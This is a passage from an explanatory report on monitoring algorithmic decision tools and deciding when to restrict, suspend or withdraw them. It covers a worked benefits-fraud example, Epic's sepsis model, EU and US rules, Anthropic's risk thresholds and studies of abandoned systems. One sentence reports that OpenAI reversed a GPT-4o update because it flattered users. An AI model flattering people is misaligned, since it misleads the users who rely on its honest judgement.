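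Their software, also called dashi, measures the distance between two months' data, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). This distance is a poor guide to harm. If people with several weekly-paid jobs rose from 10% to 20% of applicants, the distance for that feature would be only about 0.12, but the office would make about a third more needless checks. If an update changed the format of every date of birth, the distance could be 1 without affecting any applicant.

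Data feeds can fail in ways that developers don't foresee. *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model* describes a Danish model that uses 84 variables to predict infection or the need for treatment in leukaemia patients. When the team connected it to live hospital records, important variables were missing more often than expected.

### Late and missing outcomes

The most direct evidence about a tool is whether its flags turn out to be right, but this evidence arrives late. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that a lender may learn of a default only months after making the loan. The benefits office waits about three weeks for the result of an average check. Its early results can also be misleading. If officials close the simplest cases first, and most of those contain no error, the latest month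 will always seem to have low precision. The office should wait until officials have closed nearly all of a month's cases before comparing it with other months.

Waiting doesn't reveal errors in applications that nobody checks. Suppose a delivery company starts paying its riders through an app that the tool's data don't cover, and missed errors double from 400 to 800 a year. Officials would still find errors in 30% of flagged applications, so precision would stay the same while the true positive rate fell from 60% to 43%.

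The office can detect this by checking a random sample of the applications that the tool passes. In a normal year, a sample of 500 from the 18,000 passed applications would contain about 11 errors, which suggests about 400 missed errors in total, with a 95% range of roughly 200 to 700. The true positive rate could then be from 46% to 75%. A sample of 2,000 would narrow that range to 53% to 68%, but would take as much work as checking every flagged application.

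In the year of the delivery riders, the sample of 500 would contain about 22 errors. If the office investigates whenever it finds 18 or more, it will detect the doubling more than 80% of the time and raise a false alarm in fewer than 4% of normal years. The checks would take about 1,500 hours, and officials could do them from the papers on file, as in a silent run.

### Detecting a fall in precision

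Suppose precision slips from 30% to 24%. A run of bad luck can look the same, so the office needs enough investigated flags to tell the two apart. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, which looks only for a fall, and an 80% chance of detecting it, the number is:

*n* = [1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² ÷ (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

With *p*₀ = 0.30 and *p*₁ = 0.24, *n* is about 345. The office would expect 103 or 104 of these flags to be right, and would raise an alarm at 89 or fewer. At 2,000 flags a year, 345 take nine weeks to accumulate, and officials need about three more weeks to finish the last checks. In those 12 weeks the lower precision would cause about 28 extra needless checks, which is tolerable. But for a subgroup that receives a tenth of the flags, 345 would take 90 weeks to accumulate.

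The calculation assumes that the office tests the tool only once. If it tests every new block of 345 flags, a stable tool will cause at least one false alarm in about one year out of four. A manager who checks every Monday and worries whenever the recent figures are below the line will get many more false alarms. After a few of them, staff may ignore a real one.

Sequential tests allow for repeated looks. One of them, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, is a control chart that the office could keep in a spreadsheet:

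1. Start at zero.
2. Add 0.082 whenever a check finds no error, and subtract 0.223 whenever it finds one. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
3. Investigate when the total reaches 4.

The two steps are ln(0.76 ÷ 0.70) and ln(0.24 ÷ 0.30), which compare how likely each result is at 24% precision and at 30%. While precision is 30%, the subtractions slightly outweigh the additions and the total keeps returning to zero, but at 24% the total tends to climb. With a limit of 4, a tool whose precision stays at 30% triggers a false alarm about once every three years. A fall to 24% triggers an alarm after about 350 flags on average, and a fall to 17% after about 130.

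An alarm doesn't identify the cause. If the office prevented a quarter of all errors by rewriting its confusing question about savings, precision would fall to about 24%, even though the tool was as good as before at telling applications with errors from those without.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for hospital records, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

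In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside test of Epic's sepsis prediction model. They used the records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's ranking score was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

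At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, giving a true positive rate of 33% and a precision of 12%. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics, so staff had to deal with about 38 flagged stays for each patient whose treatment the model might have sped up. The researchers thought the billing codes Epic had used to decide who had sepsis were too imprecise, but they didn't think Epic had miscalculated.

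Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites ranking scores for the first version ranging from 0.47 to 0.83. One likely weakness was the model's use of antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, because a doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems just after those systems launched it, while the first version ran silently in the background.

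| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking score | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Precision at a true positive rate of 60% | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version did better in all four systems, but most of its alerts were still false. One system needed a threshold of 14 to find 60% of sepsis cases and another needed 37, so a hospital can't safely copy another hospital's threshold. The study also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan test, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

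For *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently at the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham group, covering 198,494 visits. They calculated the ranking score every week for nearly six months and found no drift. But the score depended on how they defined sepsis. It was 0.89 under the definition used to train the model, 0.94 under one based on hospital quality reporting, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. If a hospital changed its definition during monitoring, the score would therefore rise or fall abruptly. The score also depended on when the predictions were made. An order for a lactate test suggests that a doctor already suspects sepsis, and when the researchers counted only predictions made before such an order, the score fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

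### When acting on an alert changes the outcome

If a doctor acts on an alert and prevents the illness, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records because no illness followed. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this problem. When alerts raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, measured precision was about 65% too low, although the model had not changed. A hospital relying on that measurement could abandon a model because its alerts were preventing illness.

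*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients and still appear accurate. For example, if doctors withhold treatment from patients who are predicted to do badly, those patients will do badly and the predictions will come true.

Hiding the alerts for a random group of patients would solve the measurement problem, but that is hard to justify once alerts are part of normal care. Ansari and colleagues propose a correction instead. In simplified form:

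corrected precision = observed precision + (share of all patients whose illness the alerts prevented ÷ share of all patients flagged)

If a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients and 40 of those 200 fall ill, its observed precision is 20%. If the alerts led to treatment that kept another 20 patients well, its corrected precision is (40 + 20) ÷ 200, or 30%. The hospital has to estimate the number kept well separately, from the effect of the treatment and the increase in its use. A poor estimate makes the correction wrong, and the method has so far worked only in simulations.

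The benefits office has a milder version of this problem. An applicant who gets a letter may correct her reported earnings before an official opens the file, and the check then finds nothing wrong. The office can avoid this by saving each application as it stood on the day it was flagged.

### Whether a change matters to the decision

With enough data, an ordinary drift test will detect changes that make no practical difference. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, propose a test called RADAR, which raises an alarm only if a different decision would now be better by more than a chosen tolerance. It estimates this quantity:

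gap = average loss from the current decision − average loss from the best available decision

Both averages are for current conditions. The benefits office could apply the method to its decision threshold as follows:

1. Infer the trade-off behind the original decision from the old data. Suppose 20% of applications scoring just above 0.70 contained an error. If 0.70 was the best threshold in the office's view, it was treating a missed error as four times as bad as a needless check, because 0.20 × 4 = 0.80 × 1.
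2. Use half of the recent cases to find the threshold that would now be best under the same trade-off.
3. Use the other half, as held-out data, to compare the two thresholds.

If the number of applications rose by half but their mix stayed the same, 0.70 would still be the best threshold. If errors just above 0.70 became half as common, the office should raise the threshold. The office also needs outcomes for applications below the threshold, which it gets only from its random sample.

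Zheng and colleagues tested RADAR on a simulated shop that divides its space between clothes, shoes and accessories, using pictures of products to represent customers' orders. When they changed the pictures substantially but kept demand for each group the same, an ordinary test for changed data raised an alarm in all 50 runs, while RADAR raised one in 6% of them. When they changed demand so that the shop needed a new plan, RADAR raised an alarm in 68% of runs, the ordinary test in 66%, and a test that tracked only the losses from the current plan in 4%.

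Zheng and colleagues also examined a plan that grouped Atlanta's 78 police patrol areas into six zones from December 2011 to March 2019. The ordinary test raised an alarm at every check from the start, while RADAR first raised one in June 2016. The replacement plan cut the imbalance in workload by 43%. This is encouraging, but it's one case examined in hindsight, and nobody knows exactly when the old plan became inadequate. RADAR also depends on the organisation describing its losses correctly, and the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that a decision is still good. They leave explicit control for repeated checks to future work.

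### Replaying changes on old cases

Leest and colleagues estimate a model's current performance before outcomes arrive by applying the changes seen in live data to old cases with known outcomes.

Testers can estimate a model's current performance by reweighting old cases to match new data, but this works only if they know whether the people changed or the data feed broke. Leest and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate on a scale from 0 to 1. When customers really became less active, the estimate was within about 0.01 of the true score. When a fault recorded zero activity for half the customers, the estimate was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming that nothing had changed.

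Suppose the payroll link fails for 20% of the benefits office's applications. The office could proceed like this:

1. Take last year's applications with known outcomes, including the random sample of unflagged ones.
2. Delete the earnings from a random 20% of them, and fill the gaps exactly as the live software does.
3. Reweight the applications to match the current mix of applicants, using only fields that the fault has not affected.
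4. Run the tool on them and calculate its error rates.
5. Repeat the test with the earnings restored. The difference estimates how much a repair would help.

On the music service's data with simulated missing fields, this method misjudged the F1 score by 6.8 points out of 100 on average, compared with 9.9 for reweighting alone and 11.2 for assuming no change. But for a model predicting loan defaults, assuming no change gave a slightly more accurate F1 score than this method when fields were missing.

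A simulated 12-week case showed how the method could help staff decide what to fix. In week 6, correcting a fault in the payment data would have helped most. Repairing a failed link to customer profiles would have gained little, even though it affected many customers. In week 8, the method missed a sharp fall in performance when the share of customers who cancelled nearly doubled. The researchers couldn't establish the cause. The method assumes that similar customers still behave as they used to, so it can't reproduce a change in that behaviour. The researchers introduced the faults themselves and usually assumed that the tester had identified them. Identifying faults will be harder in a real organisation.

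### What should trigger a reassessment

The Office of Management and Budget requires US agencies to monitor high-impact AI for unforeseen circumstances and for changes to the system, its data or the context of its use. It sets no frequency and no numerical limits, so each agency has to choose its own. For the benefits office, planned changes such as a new threshold already trigger a new assessment. It could add these results from monitoring:

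- The CUSUM total reaches 4.
- The yearly sample of 500 unflagged applications contains 18 or more errors.
- More than 2% of applications arrive without earnings data.
- Any score changes in a fixed set of 200 old applications.
- The override rate halves or doubles within three months.
- Three appeals in a month succeed for the same reason.
- Someone uses the score for a purpose that the assessment doesn't cover.
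- One person suffers severe harm, such as an eviction, after a flag.

The numbers are invented, and the office should adjust them after a year of normal use. A named person should receive each alarm and check the data feeds and the software version, which takes an hour, before studying changes in the applicants. Some alarms will need only a repair. If an alarm is still unexplained after two weeks, it should go to someone with the power to halt the tool.

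### Monitoring and incident reports under the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use, following a written plan. The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendments, published by the Council of the EU, removed the harmonised plan to give providers more flexibility. Deployers hold much of the evidence. For example, the benefits office's provider can't calculate precision unless the office shares the results of its checks, so their contract should specify which results the office will send and how often.

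Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. An incident counts even if the system caused it only indirectly. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the reporting deadlines range from 2 to 15 days, depending on the severity and type of incident.

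A gradual fall in precision would probably not count as a serious incident, so it belongs in the monitoring plan. A wrongly stopped benefit might count if it seriously damaged the applicant's health or breached her fundamental rights. The office would usually hear of such a case before the provider did, and would have to tell the provider quickly for it to meet its deadline.

Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists these duties as in force since 2 August 2026. But they apply only to high-risk systems, so for a benefits tool they are probably postponed to December 2027. Until then, a European office that wants its provider to monitor the tool and report incidents should require both in the contract.

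## Deciding whether to restrict, suspend or withdraw

When testing or monitoring reveals a fault, the benefits office can restrict the tool in several ways, suspend it or withdraw it. The right choice depends on where the fault lies, whether anyone can repair it, and how much harm it does in the meantime.

### Responses from mildest to strongest

| Response | Finding that calls for it | When it doesn't work |
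|---|---|---|
| Raise the decision threshold | Too many needless checks, mostly just above the threshold | The tool gives some group high scores for no good reason |
| Narrow the use | The faults fall on one group, purpose or source of data | The office can't tell which cases belong to it |
| Add human review | A person can see the fault in evidence the tool doesn't use | The harm comes before the review |
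| Suspend | Severe or unexplained harm, a broken data feed, an unknown software version | Nobody has said what would end the suspension |
| Withdraw | The tool predicts the wrong thing, does no better than a simpler method, or fails again after a repair | The office has no other way to do the work |

The office can also change what happens after a flag without changing the model. If it dropped the rule that stops a claim after 14 days without documents, about 70 people a year would keep payments they are entitled to.

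A month's suspension would leave about 50 errors uncorrected and spare about 117 people a needless check. The office would also have to decide whether to finish or close the checks already open, which number about 115 at any time. On the first day, it should write down the conditions for ending the suspension, for example that the payroll link has worked for two weeks and that a fixed set of old applications gets its original scores again. Otherwise it may restart the system on weak evidence, as Essex Police did when it relied on its supplier's assurance about an updated algorithm.

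Withdrawal is right when no repair would help. If the tool has mostly learned which applicants officials used to check, raising the threshold would only select the applicants who most resemble the ones checked in the past.

### When human review doesn't cure the fault

Adding human review would not prevent the harm the benefits tool causes, although it looks careful and keeps the system running. An official already examines every application the tool flags, and the harm comes from that check, which 1,400 people a year go through needlessly.

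Review could help if it came earlier. Suppose an official spends ten minutes reading each flagged file before any letter goes out, recognises half of the wrong flags, and mistakenly closes one in ten of the right ones. Needless checks would fall from 1,400 to 700, and errors found would fall from 600 to 540. The reading would take about 330 hours a year and avoid 760 checks, which would have taken about 2,300 hours.

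If the official caught half of the wrong flags in every group, the false positive rate would fall from 29% to 14.5% for people with several weekly-paid jobs and from 5% to 2.5% for everyone else. The rate for the first group would still be nearly six times the rate for the second.

Early reading would not help if the official used the same faulty data as the tool. When the payroll link fails and the software shows zero earnings, she sees zero earnings too. She also cannot find any of the 400 errors that the tool misses, because nobody sends her those files.

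Reviewers may also agree with the tool by default. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That should make reviewers more willing to disagree, but it won't give them evidence that is missing from the file. The office can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by mixing in old flags it knows are wrong. If they catch one in five rather than half, the office needs a different remedy.

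### The tool compared with random checks

If the office checked 2,000 applications at random, it would find 100 errors and check 1,900 people needlessly. With the tool, it finds 600 errors and checks 1,400 people needlessly, so the tool is clearly better on both totals.

The comparison changes for people with several weekly-paid jobs, who submit a tenth of the correct applications. The tool wrongly flags about 550 of them, while random checks would needlessly select 190. Replacing the tool with random checks would therefore spare 360 people in this group a needless check but subject 860 more people outside it to one.

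Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the office cares about the way harm is distributed. Let *w* be the weight of a needless check in the worst-affected group, compared with one elsewhere, and let *v* be the number of ordinary needless checks that are as bad as one missed error. Random checks are better if:

360*w* > 860 + 500*v*

*w* has to be more than about 2.4 if the office ignores missed errors, and more than about 7.9 if it treats a missed error as four times as bad as a needless check, as assumed earlier for its threshold of 0.70.

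There are good reasons to set *w* above 1. The same people may apply every year, and at a yearly rate of 29% a person with a correct application would have an 82% chance of at least one needless check in five years, compared with 23% for everyone else. These figures assume that each year is independent, but in practice the tool would probably keep flagging the same people. The people facing the higher rate may also have smaller savings to live on while they wait. But a weight of 8 is hard to defend on these grounds alone.

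Some people would reject the weighing. They might insist on the 15% limit from the office's stress tests, however much everyone else gains. Unlike the tool, random checks meet that limit for every group.

The next table adds the office's milder options to these two. We assume that the worst-affected group submits 2,000 applications, that 100 of them contain errors, and that the tool finds 60 of those. We also assume that a higher threshold would halve the needless checks but make the tool miss a third of the errors it now finds. Total harm is the number of needless checks plus four times the number of missed errors.

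| Option | Needless checks | Errors found | False positive rate, worst-affected group | False positive rate, everyone else | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the tool as it is | 1,400 | 600 | 29% | 5% | 3,000 |
| Raise the threshold | 700 | 400 | 14.5% | 2.5% | 3,100 |
| Read each file before sending a letter | 700 | 540 | 14.5% | 2.5% | 2,540 |
| Check the worst-affected group at random (one in ten), and use the tool for the rest | 1,040 | 550 | 10% | 5% | 2,840 |
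| Check 2,000 applications at random | 1,900 | 100 | 10% | 10% | 5,500 |
| Check nobody | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 4,000 |

By this measure, checking people only at random is worse than checking nobody, because it puts 19 people through a needless check for every error it finds. Small-scale random checks can still be worth doing for monitoring, and they may deter fraud.

Reading files early has the lowest total harm. Random checks for the worst-affected group alone come second, but they protect that group better. They become the best option when *w* is above about 4.5. The office could also combine the two. The figures depend heavily on the assumptions, especially that officials can recognise half of the wrong flags, so the office should try this on old cases first.

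The office should state in the assessment how it weighed the options. It might write that it considers a missed error as bad as four needless checks, and that no group making up at least a tenth of applicants may face a false positive rate above 15%, even if the office finds fewer errors as a result. A claimants' group could then argue that the limit should be 10%. If the office writes only that the benefits "outweigh" the risks, the claimants' group has nothing specific to dispute. As with pass marks, the office should settle the weights before it compares the options.

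### Who can make the decision

An official who accepts the remaining risks has to sign for the chosen option. The Office of Management and Budget tells US agencies to give this power to trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level", and encourages them to choose people accountable for the results of the work the AI supports. Such officials know the work and can act quickly. But the head of the benefits office's fraud team would get credit for finding the 600 errors and wouldn't hear from most of the 1,400 people checked needlessly. A director who also answers for complaints and appeals would be a better choice. The US memorandum also requires the agency to show the independent reviewer's comments to whoever accepts the risk.

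A good risk acceptance is specific and temporary. For example, the director might accept 1,400 needless checks a year from one version of the tool, at a threshold of 0.70, for 12 months. If the provider installs a new version, the acceptance no longer applies.

The deployer can stop using a system, but it can't protect the people affected by other customers' use of it. The provider can disable the system for everyone or stop supplying it, which could leave the benefits office without a tool at short notice. Regulators can order either of them to act if the law gives them that power. A court can too, but usually only after someone has sued.

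### The US rule on non-compliant systems

US agencies must "safely discontinue" a high-impact AI use that does not meet the required practices, unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver. They have to stop only the AI function and can keep the rest of the software running. These rules do not cover national security systems, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the required practices.

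A waiver covers one or more of the practices for a particular system. The officer can grant one only if a written risk assessment shows that following the practice would increase overall risk or seriously disrupt critical operations. The officer can't delegate the decision, must report it and the supporting evidence to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days, and can revoke the waiver at any time. The agency must also publish a summary, as far as the law and government policy allow. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) traces the waivers to the Biden administration's earlier memorandum but says the explicit duty to disclose them is new.

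The benefits office would find it hard to meet these conditions. Skipping an impact assessment would not make applicants safer. Losing the tool would make the office's work less efficient but would not stop it, since its officials found 400 errors a year when they chose the files themselves.

The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) describes chief AI officers, who grant the waivers, as "change agents and AI advocates", although it also makes them responsible for reducing the risks of high-impact AI. An officer whom the agency judges by how much AI it adopts has a reason to grant waivers. The memorandum gives members of the public no rights, so anyone who wants to sue over a bad waiver has to rely on another law.

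The rule is also much stricter about procedure than about harm. Agencies must have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that isn't "performing at an appropriate level", but the memorandum doesn't define that level. They must also stop using the AI if they can't properly reduce its risks. If the benefits office were a federal agency, it would have to switch off a fair tool that had no impact assessment, but it could keep a tool that wrongly flags 29% of one group if it had completed every document and an official had accepted the risk.

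### Correction, suspension and withdrawal under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides the power to stop a high-risk system among the provider, the deployer and the national market surveillance authority. The dates in the table apply to the uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding who is eligible for benefits.

| Article | Who must act | When | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
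| 20 | Provider | It has reason to think that the system breaks the Act | Immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it | 2 December 2027 |
| 26(5) | Deployer | It has reason to think that the system may present a risk, even when used as instructed | Tell the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspend use | 2 December 2027 |
| 79 | Authority | It has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk | Evaluate the system and, if it breaks the Act, order its correction, withdrawal or recall | 2 August 2026 |
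| 82 | Authority | A high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk | Order measures to remove the risk | 2 August 2026 |

Article 20 of the EU AI Act requires a provider that learns of a risk to investigate the cause, together with any deployer that reported it, and to inform the authorities. The Act uses "withdraw" narrowly, to mean stopping the supply of a system. Taking a system back from customers or disabling it for them is a "recall".

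To suspend a system, the deployer needs only a reason to think that it may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, not proof. Every decision system carries some risk, but the Act takes its definition of risk from EU product safety law, which covers only risks beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. The benefits office would therefore have to decide whether a false positive rate of 29% is acceptable for one group. If its assessment already sets a limit of 15%, the office would find it hard to argue that 29% is acceptable.

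The European Commission's *Article 79* gives the operator at most 15 working days to carry out the authority's order. The benefits office could raise a threshold or exempt a group in that time, but its provider could hardly retrain and properly test a model. If the operator doesn't comply, the authority can provisionally ban or restrict the system in its own country. The measure counts as justified if neither the Commission nor another member state's authority objects within three months.

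Authorities have had their powers since 2 August 2026, the general start date in *Article 113*, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed most of the duties they would enforce against a benefits tool. For now they can use Article 79 against systems that the Act bans, or against those that break its transparency rules and present a risk. A recital reproduced by Springlex lists both among the procedure's targets. The European Commission's *Article 82* doesn't require a breach, but it's doubtful whether an authority could use it against a benefits tool before December 2027, because the rules that define a high-risk system are also in the postponed part of the Act. An office that wants a duty to suspend before then has to write one into its own rules.

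Article 26 also contains a much stricter rule on when to stop, which takes the decision away from the police. Police who use AI to search recorded footage for a suspect's face must, with some exceptions, ask a court or an independent administrative authority for permission within 48 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data.

### Capability thresholds at AI developers

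Companies that develop general-purpose models also have to decide whether to hold one back. Some describe dangerous abilities in advance and say what precautions they will take if a model has them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, help them develop new ones, carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, or automate research. Unlike the benefits office, which can count the people its tool has harmed, a developer has to estimate what strangers might do with a model before they have access to it.

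In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's tests and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. The company had been worried enough to hold a 24-hour review before letting its staff use an early version widely. Tests then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic restricted access to a small number of partners, for defensive work. None of the thresholds required this restriction, and the system card states that the decision did not stem from the policy.

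The same document shows that a decision can depend on how a threshold is worded. At the time, a model met the threshold for new weapons if it could "significantly help" capable teams to build something far deadlier than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview did not meet it, because the model was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning and strategic judgement. It acknowledged that on a "very literal reading" this model and many others already gave such help, by making people more productive, and said it would probably revise the wording. On 26 May Anthropic revised the threshold, which now requires a model that can replace scarce world-class experts.

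The revision makes sense if the old wording covered models that nobody thought dangerous. But the company also relaxed a limit soon after building a model that arguably exceeded it. Publishing the old and new versions side by side, as Anthropic does, lets readers see the change, but they still have to take the company's word for its reasons.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines how Anthropic applied the new threshold to a later model when assessing its chemical and biological (CB) risk. It agrees that the model probably doesn't cross the threshold, but finds the evidence thin. The conclusion rested mostly on the judgement of experts, possibly fewer than ten, with only three assessing chemical weapons. In an automated test of designing RNA sequences, people had two to three hours, while the model had a text allowance worth about $50. The review estimates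 that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated what the model can do. Anthropic also disclosed no outside check of its CB findings, although it had given outsiders access to study other risks.

These criticisms show that a threshold is only as reliable as the tests behind it, though they don't show that Anthropic reached the wrong answer. A company could follow its stop rule exactly and still release a model with a dangerous ability because nobody had tried hard enough to find it.

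### Fixed stop rules and case-by-case judgement

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment, first made in 2023, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026 the company replaced this firmer commitment with planned precautions that it expects to take whatever its competitors do, and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry that it will not commit to alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It says this situation has not yet arisen.

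The argument that a rival would step in if a system were suspended has some force for a company with competitors, though any of them could use it to justify carrying on. It has almost none for a public body, because if a benefits office suspends the tool it uses to flag applicants, no other office will start flagging them instead.

A better objection to fixed rules is that nobody can foresee every danger. Anthropic's main worry about Mythos Preview was hacking, which the company's thresholds did not cover, but it restricted the model anyway. Fixed rules can also be impossible to satisfy, as was Amsterdam's demand for certainty that Smart Check would not discriminate.

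When an organisation relies on judgement rather than fixed rules, outsiders have little to hold it to. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited a four-month delay in releasing Mythos when defending the company's record on safety. The delay may well have been wise, but no rule required it, so Anthropic could equally have chosen one month. Similarly, in the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", but a reader can't tell from these words what level of risk would have stopped the release.

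For a decision system, the cost of a mistaken stop should determine how automatic the rule is. A week's suspension of the benefits tool leaves about 12 errors uncorrected, and officials can look for them later, so the office can afford a fixed rule that sometimes stops the tool without good reason. Withdrawal is harder to reverse and depends on facts that the office can't list in advance, such as whether the provider can repair the fault. The office could combine the two approaches:

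- It suspends the tool on the same day if a flag leads to an eviction, or if a monitoring alarm is still unexplained after two weeks.
- An official outside the fraud team decides whether to restart it, using conditions written on the first day of the suspension.
- After six months, suspension becomes withdrawal unless that official signs a new risk acceptance and publishes the reasons.
- Anyone who changes a limit after seeing a result records the old limit, the result and the reason for the change.

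## What has led to restriction or withdrawal in practice

Nobody knows how often a failed test or a critical assessment leads an organisation to stop using a decision system, because organisations rarely announce that they have stopped or explain why. Two studies of documented cases suggest that official findings contribute to many decisions to stop, usually alongside pressure from journalists, campaigners or the people affected.

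### Forty campaigns against algorithms

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 algorithms that critics wanted organisations to abandon. It defines abandonment as a decision to stop designing, developing or using an algorithm because of the harm it does or could do. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 by the time the study appeared. The algorithms range from chatbots to tools that allocate home care, and 16 of the campaigns against them took place outside the United States.

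The researchers started with cases they already knew, then searched three databases of AI incidents, asked experts and ran web searches for other countries. From these they chose cases that covered different fields and had enough public documents for a timeline. They stopped adding cases when new ones no longer raised new themes. They found that campaigns tend to go through six phases:

1. Discovery: outsiders learn that an algorithm exists or does harm. Pittsburgh tried out a predictive policing algorithm for more than a year before the public heard of it.
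2. Diagnosis: critics gather evidence. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with nurses to estimate how a proposed algorithm would change home care for 1,200 patients.
3. Dissemination: critics publicise what they have found. Oregon decided to drop a tool for predicting child maltreatment two weeks after an Associated Press story about it.
4. Dialogue: the owner responds. When a user described harmful advice from a US eating disorder charity's chatbot, an executive accused her of lying, then took it back.
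5. Decision: the owner keeps, repairs or abandons the algorithm, or a court or legislature forces it to stop. Epic's replacement of its sepsis model counts as a repair.
6. Death: the owner winds the algorithm down, and people seek redress for past harm.

Campaigns can skip phases or return to earlier ones. Johnson and colleagues also identified seven factors that affected whether an organisation abandoned an algorithm and how long it took.

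| Factor | What made abandonment quicker or easier |
|---|---|
| Users or subjects | Consumers used the algorithm themselves, so they were more likely to know about it |
| Purpose | The owner had stated it clearly enough for critics to dispute it |
| Dependencies | Nothing else relied on the algorithm |
| Public notice | The owner announced its plans before using the algorithm |
| Access | Outsiders could test it |
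| Visibility | Critics got press coverage or wide attention online |
| Law | Legislators banned a type of algorithm, which was quicker than suing under existing law |

OpenAI reversed its GPT-4o update within days, which fits the first row because users could see the flattery for themselves. The benefits office's tool would be much harder to remove, because applicants may not know it exists, they can't test it, and the office plans its checks around it.

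Owners voluntarily gave up most of the 24 algorithms, and relatively few publicly explained why. When a court or regulator enforced existing law, the decision took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home care, and their lawyers spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to reach a settlement.

### Reasons for cancelling 61 public systems

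In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) at the Data Justice Lab counted the reasons for ending automated public systems. They searched news reports and government documents, asked experts for examples, and found 61 cases in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Governments cancelled or paused 3 of the systems during development, 9 after a pilot and 31 after putting them into use. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums that the researchers classed as pre-emptive, although police may already have tried the technology in some of those places.

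| Reason | Systems | Share of 61 |
|---|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system worked | 31 | 51% |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 | 43% |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or discrimination | 13 | 21% |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 | 20% |
| Political intervention | 8 | 13% |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 | 10% |
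| Other | 5 | 8% |
| The company stopped offering the system | 3 | 5% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because most cases had several reasons. The categories also don't cleanly separate formal findings from outside pressure. An agency's doubts about whether a system works could come from a careful evaluation or from a general loss of confidence. Nine of the 19 legal actions were political decisions by city councils to ban facial recognition or predictive policing. Critical reviews by government bodies contributed to 12 cancellations, and nearly all of those systems had also received critical press coverage.

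Among the 31 systems already in use, government reviews or legal challenges led to the end of 18, and critical media coverage contributed to the end of 17. Formal findings therefore do end systems, but many came from inspectors, privacy commissioners and courts after the system had already affected people. More encouragingly, the German state of Baden-Württemberg asked outside reviewers to evaluate PRECOBS, a predictive policing system it was trying out, and their review informed its decision to stop.

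### What these samples cannot show

Neither study can show how often organisations abandon decision systems, because both start from cases that were already public. Johnson and colleagues found that 24 of 40 algorithms had been abandoned, but this doesn't imply a 60% abandonment rate overall, since they looked only for algorithms that someone had abandoned or wanted abandoned.

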